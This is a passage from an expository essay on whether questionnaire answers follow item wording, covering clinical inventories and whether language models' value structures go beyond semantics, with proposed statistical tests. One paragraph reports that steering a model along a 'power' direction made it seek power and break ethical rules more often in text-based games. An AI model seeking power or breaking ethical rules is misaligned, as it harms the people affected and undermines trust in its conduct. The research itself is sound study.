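Martin Lopez, Joyner and Thompson, in *Natural Language Semantics Encode Key Dimensions of Psychopathology*, compared wording with answers for three clinical inventories. Their results are evidence against the idea that answers about behaviour follow the wording less closely. The accuracy was .57 for an inventory of externalizing problems, which include acts such as stealing and drug use, compared with .26 for one of internalizing problems, such as depression and anxiety, and .28 for one of problematic personality traits. This doesn't refute the idea, because items about drugs may simply be easy to tell apart from items about theft, but it makes it unlikely that behaviour alone explains the 2014 failure.

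### Language as a record of people

If language reflects which characteristics occur together in people, the same structure should also appear in texts that were not written as questionnaires. *Uncovering the structure of psychopathology through large scale text analysis* tested this with 87,007 descriptions of mental health from more than 55,000 Reddit users. The posts came from 27 forums, each devoted to a diagnosis or a problematic trait. The researchers embedded the posts, calculated how similar the forums were and factor-analysed the similarities. The resulting structure corresponded closely to HiTOP, a classification psychologists have built from how symptoms occur together in people.

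Questionnaire authors didn't choose the sentences in these forum posts, so their selection of items can't be the whole explanation for why wording predicts answers. But the posts may not be an independent record of experience, because people who join a forum for a diagnosis have often read about it and may describe themselves in clinicians' terms.

An analysis of four questionnaires on depression, anxiety, psychosis risk and autism gives similar evidence. It compared their wording with more than 50,000 sets of answers, according to a press release carried by the science news service idw. Language models captured which symptoms commonly occur together, such as a lack of drive and a loss of pleasure. Someone could report one of these and deny the other without contradiction, so if a model represents them as similar, it has probably learned something about depressed people and not just about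 synonyms.

Language is an imperfect record, though. Yanitski and Westbury mention a study of occupations in which health-care jobs ranked lower when the ranking was based on text than on a socioeconomic index, plausibly because words like "nurse" appear alongside words for illness. Which topics appear together also depends on what people find worth writing about.

### Items the models had not seen

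*Do societal concepts and experiences of psychopathology align?* describes a test with a questionnaire that was new to both the language models and the 780 participants. The questionnaire covered 71 dimensions of mental health problems. The researchers factor-analysed the answers and compared the resulting factors with groupings of the items by meaning, which they obtained from the embeddings of two models and by asking ChatGPT to sort the items. These groupings matched 77% of the factors.

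As with the questionnaires that GPT-4 wrote, there was no published scoring key to memorise, but the models had presumably read a great deal about the problems themselves. This doesn't matter if the aim is to find out what language contains, but it means that a new questionnaire on an old subject is only partly new to the models.

With published inventories, the model may still be recognising items from its training text. Yanitski and Westbury used a model built from a language model trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers describe this text only in broad terms, so outsiders cannot check whether it included the inventory. Even the documentation for the answers that Yanitski and Westbury used as their benchmark lists the items with their traits. They propose rewording every item without changing its meaning and embedding the new versions. If these matched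 the existing answers much less closely, the model had probably relied on recognising the original items. This test would need no new respondents, but they leave it to future work.

The study with the new questionnaire treats the groupings based on meaning as society's concepts and people's answers as their experience. It concludes that common knowledge about mental health problems is largely accurate. But according to the semantic theory, the 77% could equally mean that participants answered in line with society's concepts, whatever they had experienced. The 16 mismatches are harder to explain this way.

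### A factor that only the answers contained

The Japanese study of psychiatric symptoms, *Language or Syndrome?* (Kojima, Soda and Yamashita, 2026), gives an example of such a mismatch. It investigated where the general factor of psychopathology comes from. People who report more of one kind of symptom tend to report more of nearly every other kind, and many researchers explain this with a general factor above the narrower ones. Soda, Murata and colleagues extracted such a hierarchy from the answers of about 1,000 people in *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population*. The general factor could reflect a vulnerability that all disorders share, or only the similarity between descriptions of distress.

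Kojima and colleagues compared the embeddings of 145 symptom items in Japanese with the answers of 985 people. Both gave a general factor, and the two had a congruence of .97. This looks like strong support for the explanation in terms of language, but congruence is easily high between two factors on which every item loads. Suppose that both sets of loadings average .50 with a standard deviation of .10 and are completely unrelated. Then

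φ = .50² / (.50² + .10²) = .25 / .26 = .96.

So .97 may show little more than that all the items load in the same direction.

The narrower factors agreed less well, and the one that joined insomnia with physical symptoms appeared only in the answers. The sentence "I sleep badly" implies nothing about headaches, so a respondent who answered purely by meaning would have no reason to link the two. A shared bodily cause could explain the link, or one complaint could lead to the other.

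This mismatch is more informative than another match would be, because nearly every explanation predicts matches. Suppose, with invented percentages, that 95% of the factors in people's answers will also appear in the wording if answers follow meaning alone, but only 75% will if answers also reflect people's lives. Each match then favours meaning alone by a factor of .95 / .75, or 1.27, while each mismatch favours the influence of people's lives by a factor of .25 / .05, or 5. It therefore takes about seven matches to cancel out one mismatch.

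The calculation assumes that the text model represents the meaning of the items accurately. If a weak model misses a similarity that any reader would notice, the mismatch reflects only a flaw in the model. The blend of extraversion and agreeableness in the personality inventory could be partly an error of this kind. The insomnia factor looks more robust, since a human reader would also consider bad sleep and headaches different complaints. Still, a model trained on more medical text might have linked them. Items that share a response format may also correlate for reasons the embeddings don't capture.

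Yanitski and Westbury report that Kojima and colleagues also calculated the same people's factor scores in two ways, once in the ordinary way and once using loadings derived from the text. The ordinary scores predicted lifetime diagnoses of mental illness better, at least for the general factor. Apparently the answers contain information about how symptoms occur together that the wording lacks, and this information matters clinically even where the congruence is .97.

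### What a rating is a rating of

An older dispute about what questionnaires measure underlies these studies. Jana Uher argued in 2025 that a rating is a judgment of a statement and doesn't measure what the statement describes. When someone agrees with "I am the life of the party", psychologists record a reaction to the sentence without observing how the person behaves at parties. Uher says psychology's cardinal error is to confuse the two. She adds that language models can't correct this error by themselves, because they also contain only descriptions.

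Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the test's results. A thermometer is valid because temperature makes the liquid in it rise. On this view, even a perfect match between wording and answers doesn't establish that an extraversion test is valid, since it doesn't show that extraversion exists or causes people's answers. For example, GPT-4 predicted the structure of the astrological questionnaire well, but that doesn't show that astrological attributes exist.

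Yanitski and Westbury accept much of this. They follow a tradition, going back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, that defines a psychological attribute by its relations to behaviour, observations and other attributes. They count agreement between wording and answers as one of these relations. They see this agreement as evidence about what a questionnaire measures, but they think it can't prove that the attribute exists and that researchers should never report it as a measure of validity.

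The match between wording and answers seems to support the attribute a questionnaire is meant to measure, but how strongly depends on why they match. Yanitski and Westbury describe wording and answers as two very different kinds of evidence. If respondents derive their answers from the wording, the two are closer to one kind of evidence counted twice. The match supports the attribute only to the extent that respondents drew on something besides the wording, and the match alone can't show whether they did.

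A poor match between wording and answers isn't necessarily a fault in the questionnaire. Borsboom has suggested that some psychiatric symptoms cause one another instead of sharing a cause. For example, a panic attack leads to worry about the next one, and the worry leads the person to avoid going out. People's answers about the three symptoms would correlate even though the symptoms differ in meaning. Yanitski and Westbury therefore predict that wording will match answers less closely for disorders of this kind, but nobody has tested this systematically.

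### What would separate the explanations

Hommel and Arslan's preregistered test shows that wording predicts answers researchers haven't yet collected, but existing scales have usually been through a round of selection. To test how much this selection contributes to the match between wording and answers, researchers could have people who don't know the theory write new items, and keep every item, including the ones that perform badly. If wording predicted the answers much less well than in published questionnaires, selection by authors would account for a good part of the usual match.

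Reports from acquaintances can test whether correlations arise only from people's wish to be consistent. If Anna rates both her mood swings and how easily she gets upset, she can make her second answer consistent with her first. A friend who rates how easily Anna gets upset can't do this without seeing Anna's answers. If people's ratings of their own mood swings correlate with their friends' ratings of how easily they get upset, the correlation must therefore come from something that both raters know about the person. It would strongly support the semantic theory if all such correlations were close to zero, whereas substantial correlations that followed the pattern predicted from the wording would favour the idea that language has recorded how people differ.

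Friends still react to sentences, so this wouldn't fully answer Uher's objection. Recordings of behaviour would do better, for example hours of sleep from a wrist sensor or the number of people someone talks to in a week. A researcher could check whether the behaviours correlate as the wording and the answers suggest. But the way observers record behaviour can itself create or hide a correlation, as Romer and Revelle found.

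The most informative items would be those for which predictions based on meaning differ from predictions based on experience. For example, insomnia and headaches occur together but sound different. Eating little out of fear of gaining weight sounds like eating little for lack of appetite, but the causes differ. A researcher could collect many examples of both kinds, have human judges rate how similar the descriptions are, and then see whether people's answers follow the descriptions or the medical facts. The same items would be useful for testing language models, which answer without bodily experience.

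## Testing whether a language model's value structure goes beyond wording

If a language model fills in a values questionnaire many times, researchers can draw a map of values from its answers, as they do from people's. Suppose that the map comes out as Schwartz's circle, with benevolence opposite power. It is tempting to conclude that the model has values organised like ours. The argument against that conclusion goes like this:

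1. The wording of a values questionnaire predicts much of the structure in people's answers.
2. Language models learn the regularities of language that make this prediction possible.
3. A model that answered purely by what the items mean would therefore show a human-like structure, whether or not it shared any human values.
4. So a human-like structure in a model's answers is weak evidence that the model shares human values.

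For the PVQ-RR, the best embeddings predicted the correlations between values with an accuracy of .74. Some direct evidence also suggests that language models have learned how psychological traits relate to one another. Hamada and colleagues used a model's similarity scores for questionnaire items to estimate the distances between aspects of temperament. These distances agreed with people's response correlations at .41 or .73, depending on whether they used mean or median scores.

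The evidence is weaker the more often a model without human values would also show the circle. Suppose 90% of models that share our values would show it, as would 75% of models that understand the items but don't share our values. Finding the circle would then multiply the odds that a model shares our values by only .90 / .75, or 1.2.

This argument removes one reason to believe that a model shares our values, but it isn't evidence that the model has different values or none. A model that did share human values would show the circle too, and knowing what "loyal" means is compatible with being loyal.

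### Structure and priorities

Even if a circle did reflect a model's values, it wouldn't show which of them had the highest priority. The invented ratings below are for two hypothetical groups of four respondents, using the questionnaire's six-point scale.

| Respondent | Group 1: benevolence | Group 1: universalism | Group 1: power | Group 2: benevolence | Group 2: universalism | Group 2: power |
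|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

In both groups, benevolence and universalism correlate .50 with each other and −.50 with power, so their maps would be identical. But the first group cares about other people and the second cares about power. Everyone's ratings in group 2 are three points lower than in group 1 on both benevolence and universalism and three points higher on power, which leaves the correlations unchanged. The maps would still match after subtracting each respondent's average rating, as value researchers do, because everyone's average in group 2 is lower by the same one point. The difference appears in each group's average rating of each value, which would matter to anyone deciding which group should run a hospital.

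Researchers have also compared models' priorities with people's, and the results seem to conflict. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, found that models' rankings of the 19 values often correlated above .8 with the usual human ranking, which puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and found that most models were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. Differences in average scores accounted for about 92% of the gap.

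Both findings can be true, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are. A model that always rates benevolence 6 and power 1 ranks them in the same order as most people do, but no country's averages are likely to be that far apart.

### Where a model's variation comes from

Correlations in a survey depend on differences between people, but running a single model repeatedly is more like asking one respondent again and again. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 moral statements. They ran each model ten times at each of two randomness settings. Some models gave nearly the same ranking every time, and Zheng and colleagues treat the structure as undefined when the runs vary too little. Even when the runs do vary, the comparison is uneven, because the model's variation comes from randomness in its output rather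 than from differences in moral outlook.

To create variation, Rozen and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, in sets of 300 runs, with five kinds of prompt. For each set, they drew a map of the 19 values and fitted it to the map from people's answers. The table shows the range of misfit across models and settings, where 0 means the two maps coincide.

| Prompt | What differed between the runs | Misfit to the human map |
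|---|---|---|
| Basic | Male or female version of the questionnaire, and any randomness in the output | .42–.92 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby to adopt | .15–.75 |
| Name | Title and surname to adopt | .12–.71 |
| Persona | Short character sketch, written by the model | .22–.58 |
| Value anchor | A value to identify with | .10–.23 |

By a rough calculation, two random maps of 19 points scaled to the same size have a misfit of about .92. GPT-4 scored .88 and .92 with the basic prompt, so its map was hardly closer to the human one than a random map would be. Rozen and colleagues conclude that we can't treat language models as individuals with a coherent set of value priorities.

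The value anchors worked much better. For these, Rozen and colleagues took phrases from another questionnaire that measures the same 19 values and told the models to answer as a person who is, for example, "obeying all rules and laws". The models rated the anchored value highest and gave lower ratings to values further from it on the circle, roughly along a sine curve.

A curve of this shape is enough to produce the circle. Let α*ᵢ* be the angle of value *i* on the circle, and suppose that a respondent anchored at angle θ gives this value the score cos(α*ᵢ* − θ). If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between values *i* and *j* across respondents is

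*r*(*i*, *j*) = cos(α*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ*).

These are exactly the correlations of an ideal circle, so a model can produce them just by knowing which values go with the anchor and which go against it. The models do have this knowledge, since nobody told them how to rate the other 18 values. But we shouldn't infer from it that they hold the anchor value, because an actor needs the same knowledge to play a tyrant and may not want power.

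The anchored answers may still contain more than the wording does. The best embedding map's congruence with the human map suggests a misfit of very roughly .28, a little worse than that of the anchored answers. A fairer baseline would use the anchors too. A researcher could score every item by its semantic similarity to each anchor phrase, treat each anchor's scores as one respondent's answers, and draw a map from all the respondents together.

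A model can also go beyond wording by knowing about people. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave several models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to 20 personality items. The models had to predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress and coping. The correlations between the predicted scores matched those between people's actual scores very closely (*R*² above .88), and a baseline computed from semantic similarity did much worse. In this study the variation came from 816 real people, so the result shows how well the models knew what people are like. It has no bearing on what the models themselves value. (The baseline may also have been too easy to beat. It was a single cross-encoder trained to score relevance, and cross-encoders gave very uneven results when researchers used them to predict German speakers' answers.)

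The closest equivalent to a sample of people would be a sample of different models, each answering without a persona. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* collected such answers from 50 models on 45 questionnaires. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in their scores. Models that scored high on it tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with items that make the respondent look good. The component doesn't resemble any of the human traits that the questionnaires were designed to measure. The study reduced each questionnaire to one score, so its results can't show whether the separate values would form a circle across models.

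In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined 33 models with 21 prompts and analysed free text instead of ratings. The prompts were most likely a major source of variation themselves. They found five factors, including social responsibility, risk-taking and rule-following, rather than Schwartz's values. The structure a model appears to have thus depends a good deal on what the researchers allow to vary.

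### Questionnaire answers and ordinary replies

People also understand the items, so the value circle in their answers is weak evidence about their motives too. But we have other evidence that people share human values, such as the link between valuing tradition and reporting traditional behaviour.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of 104 real requests, many of them for advice, each with five possible replies. People had filled in short questionnaires about their values and personality, and had rated how close the replies were to their own thinking. Song and colleagues found that people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with, even for people whose data had not been used to link the replies to values and traits.

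Similar wording is unlikely to explain this, because an embedding model assigned 77% to 81% of the questionnaire items to the right value or trait, but only 11% to 26% of the replies. Identifying with a reply is still a self-report, and people may not act on the replies they like.

Song and colleagues then tested eight open models. They calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, and ranked Schwartz's ten original values by the probability of the replies linked to them. They compared this ranking with the models' answers to the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40 and PVQ-21).

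| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | .74 |
| PVQ-40 and probability of replies | .31 |
| PVQ-21 and probability of replies | .28 |

We should expect the first figure to be high because it compares two versions of the same instrument. Each model's correlation is also imprecise because it is calculated over only ten values, and with the PVQ-40 the agreement between answers and replies ranged from −.08 to .72. The difference between the averages is more reliable, and it remained when Song and colleagues adjusted for the length of the replies.

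The comparison with people isn't quite fair, though, because people rated replies that others had written, while the models' figures are the probability of producing those replies word for word. The human result is a reason to expect some agreement in models, but it can't be used as a benchmark for how much.

Models' questionnaire ratings were also more consistent than their replies. In the PVQ-40, the value an item was meant to measure explained 53% of the variance in a model's ratings, compared with 23% for random groupings of items. It explained no more than chance of the variance in the probabilities of the replies. Song and colleagues suspected that the models were recognising what each item was about, so they rewrote the items to make this less obvious. In the personality questionnaire, for example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of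 things to say".

| Questionnaire | Variance explained, original items | Variance explained, disguised items | *p* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality (BFI-44) | 49% | 24% | .004 |
| Values (PVQ-40) | 53% | 43% | .078 |

For personality, the drop was large and occurred in all eight models. For values, it was smaller, occurred in only five, and could be due to chance. People, too, might answer disguised items less consistently, because a concrete example brings in circumstances that the general statement leaves out. The experiment therefore shows that obvious wording contributes to consistency, at least for personality, but not that wording accounts for all of the consistency.

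Training a model to follow instructions seems to strengthen the effect of obvious wording. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. The variance explained by the target value rose from 42% to 61% for the original value items but stayed at 45% for the disguised ones. Training had a weaker effect on the disguised items in all four models, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

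Personas had a similar effect. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an elderly or left-wing person, the changes in their PVQ-40 answers resembled the differences between such groups in a European survey (an average cosine of .60), but the changes in the probabilities of their ordinary replies did not (−.03). A prompt can therefore produce human-like variation in questionnaire answers that doesn't extend to ordinary replies, which is a reason for caution about the value anchors as well.

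### A value circle inside the model

Researchers can also look for the structure inside a model, without relying on its questionnaire answers. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected 26,334 real user queries relevant to values and had a model respond to them. Another language model judged whether each response expressed a given value, such as benevolence. Han and colleagues then averaged the activations for the responses that expressed the value and subtracted the average for those that did not. The result is a direction in activation space that corresponds to that value.

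They computed two directions for each of the ten original values, one from the model's responses to the queries alone and one from its responses when it was instructed to prioritise that value. For each value, they then extracted the axis the two directions shared. They reduced the ten shared axes to two dimensions, which accounted for 72.5% of the variance, and the values fell into clusters that matched Schwartz's four groups. The fit to the theoretical circle was moderately good for the four groups (an *R*² of about .6 to .7) and better than chance for the ten values.

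The circle therefore appears in the model's activations as well as in its answers, but knowledge of meaning could produce it in both. Responses that express benevolence talk about helping friends, and responses that express power talk about status and control, so the directions partly reflect these topics. If the judging model often finds benevolence and universalism in the same response, that overlap alone will make their directions similar. To check, researchers could embed the same responses with an ordinary embedding model and repeat the subtraction. If this produced an equally good circle, the activations would add no evidence for shared values.

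Han and colleagues also looked at how the two directions for each value differed, and these differences did not form a circle. The circle therefore comes from what the model's unprompted expression of a value shares with its expression on request. Both would require knowing what the values mean. This result doesn't rule out that the model has values of its own, since those could use the same representations, but we would expect the same result from knowledge alone.

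The best evidence that a language model's value structure goes beyond wording comes from changing the model's activations. When Han and colleagues added the direction for a value to the activations, the model's questionnaire ratings of that value rose by about two points on the six-point scale. In a benchmark of text-based games, adding the direction for power made the model seek power and break ethical rules more often, while adding the direction for benevolence had the opposite effect.

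These directions clearly influence behaviour, so they are more than a record of which words go together, but they may not show what the model values. Finding a direction that makes a model write in French would show that the model can write in French and where that ability takes effect, but not that it favours French without intervention. To learn about the model's own priorities, we would need to measure how strongly each direction is active when researchers don't add it, and test whether this predicts what the model does.

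### A test against the wording baseline

A better test would start from three tables for the same questionnaire: the correlations in people's answers, the correlations in the models' answers, and the semantic similarities of the wording, which serve as the wording baseline. The models' correlations should preferably come from many different models without personas, for the reasons above. With 50 models, two unrelated values will typically show a chance correlation of about .14 in either direction, and more if several of the models are versions of one another.

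The researcher then correlates the models' structure with the human structure while holding the wording baseline fixed. This is called a partial correlation. If M stands for the models, H for people and W for wording, it is

*r*(M, H | W) = [*r*(M, H) − *r*(M, W) × *r*(H, W)] / √[(1 − *r*(M, W)²) × (1 − *r*(H, W)²)].

The product in the numerator is the agreement between models and people that we would expect if they had nothing in common except the wording. For the PVQ-RR, *r*(H, W) is .74. Suppose the models follow the wording more closely than people do, with an *r*(M, W) of .90 (an invented figure). The expected agreement is then .74 × .90 = .67.

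| Correlation between models and people | What is left with wording held fixed |
|---|---|
| .50 | −.57 |
| .67 | .01 |
| .80 | .46 |

Wording explains practically all of a correlation of .67 between models and people, even though the agreement would look impressive. At .80, wording leaves a substantial part of the agreement unexplained. A correlation of .50 is lower than wording alone would produce, though it may look like moderate agreement. It means that where people's answers depart from the wording, the models' answers tend to depart from it in the opposite direction.

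The remainder of .46 could still come from wording, because even quite good embeddings measure meaning imperfectly. Suppose that a perfect measure of meaning would correlate .81 with the human structure and .99 with the models' structure, and that the two structures have nothing else in common. They would then correlate .81 × .99 = .80 with each other. If the embeddings correlate .91 with the perfect measure, they would correlate .91 × .81 = .74 with the human structure and .91 × .99 = .90 with the models'. These three correlations are the ones that left the remainder of .46, which in this example would come entirely from meaning.

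A poor baseline makes this problem much worse. If an embedding model's structure correlates only .40 with both the language models' structure and people's, controlling for it lowers the correlation between language models and people only from .67 to .61, and the language models seem to have gone far beyond wording. This could easily happen in practice, because the five embedding models that researchers tried on the PVQ-RR differed greatly in how well they recovered the circle. Researchers should therefore use several good embedding models, none of them fine-tuned on people's answers, and add people's judgments of how similar the values are in meaning. If the remaining correlation shrinks each time the baseline improves, it probably reflects wording that the weaker baselines missed.

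The test can also miss values that a model does share with people. One explanation of the match between wording and answers is that language reflects real conflicts between people's motives. If so, controlling for wording also removes the effect of any such motives the model might share. A remainder close to zero would therefore leave open whether the model shares human values.

To see whether a remainder could be due to chance, the researcher needs a permutation test, since pairs that share an item are not independent. The researcher first subtracts from the human and model tables whatever the wording predicts. The next step is to shuffle the items in the models' remaining table, moving each item's row and column together, and correlate the result with what is left of the human table. If fewer than 50 of 1,000 shuffles match the people's remainder as well as the original order did, chance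 is an unlikely explanation. (Liu and colleagues shuffled the individual correlations instead, which treats every pair as a separate case.)

Another check is to reword the items and give the new versions to both people and models, so that any drop in the models' consistency can be compared with the drop in people's. It would also help to focus on cases where the wording predicts a different structure from the one found in people's answers. For example, *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* found that stimulation was closer to hedonism in the embeddings than in people's answers. If models' answers placed stimulation where people's answers do, and newly written items gave the same result, wording would be a poor explanation for the models' value structure.

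Knowledge of people would still be a good explanation for a model's value structure. The models that Liu and colleagues tested could predict how strangers' traits go together, and a model could use the same knowledge to fill in a values questionnaire like a typical person. More questionnaires won't settle this, so the last step has to be a check on behaviour. Researchers could give models tasks in which two values conflict, without naming either, and record what the models do. They could then test whether models that rate benevolence above power also choose to help someone when helping means giving up control, and whether models that more often choose in favour of one value also do so for compatible values. The replies that Song and colleagues used are a first step, but the probability of a fixed reply is not a direct measure of what a model does when it writes freely or acts on its own.
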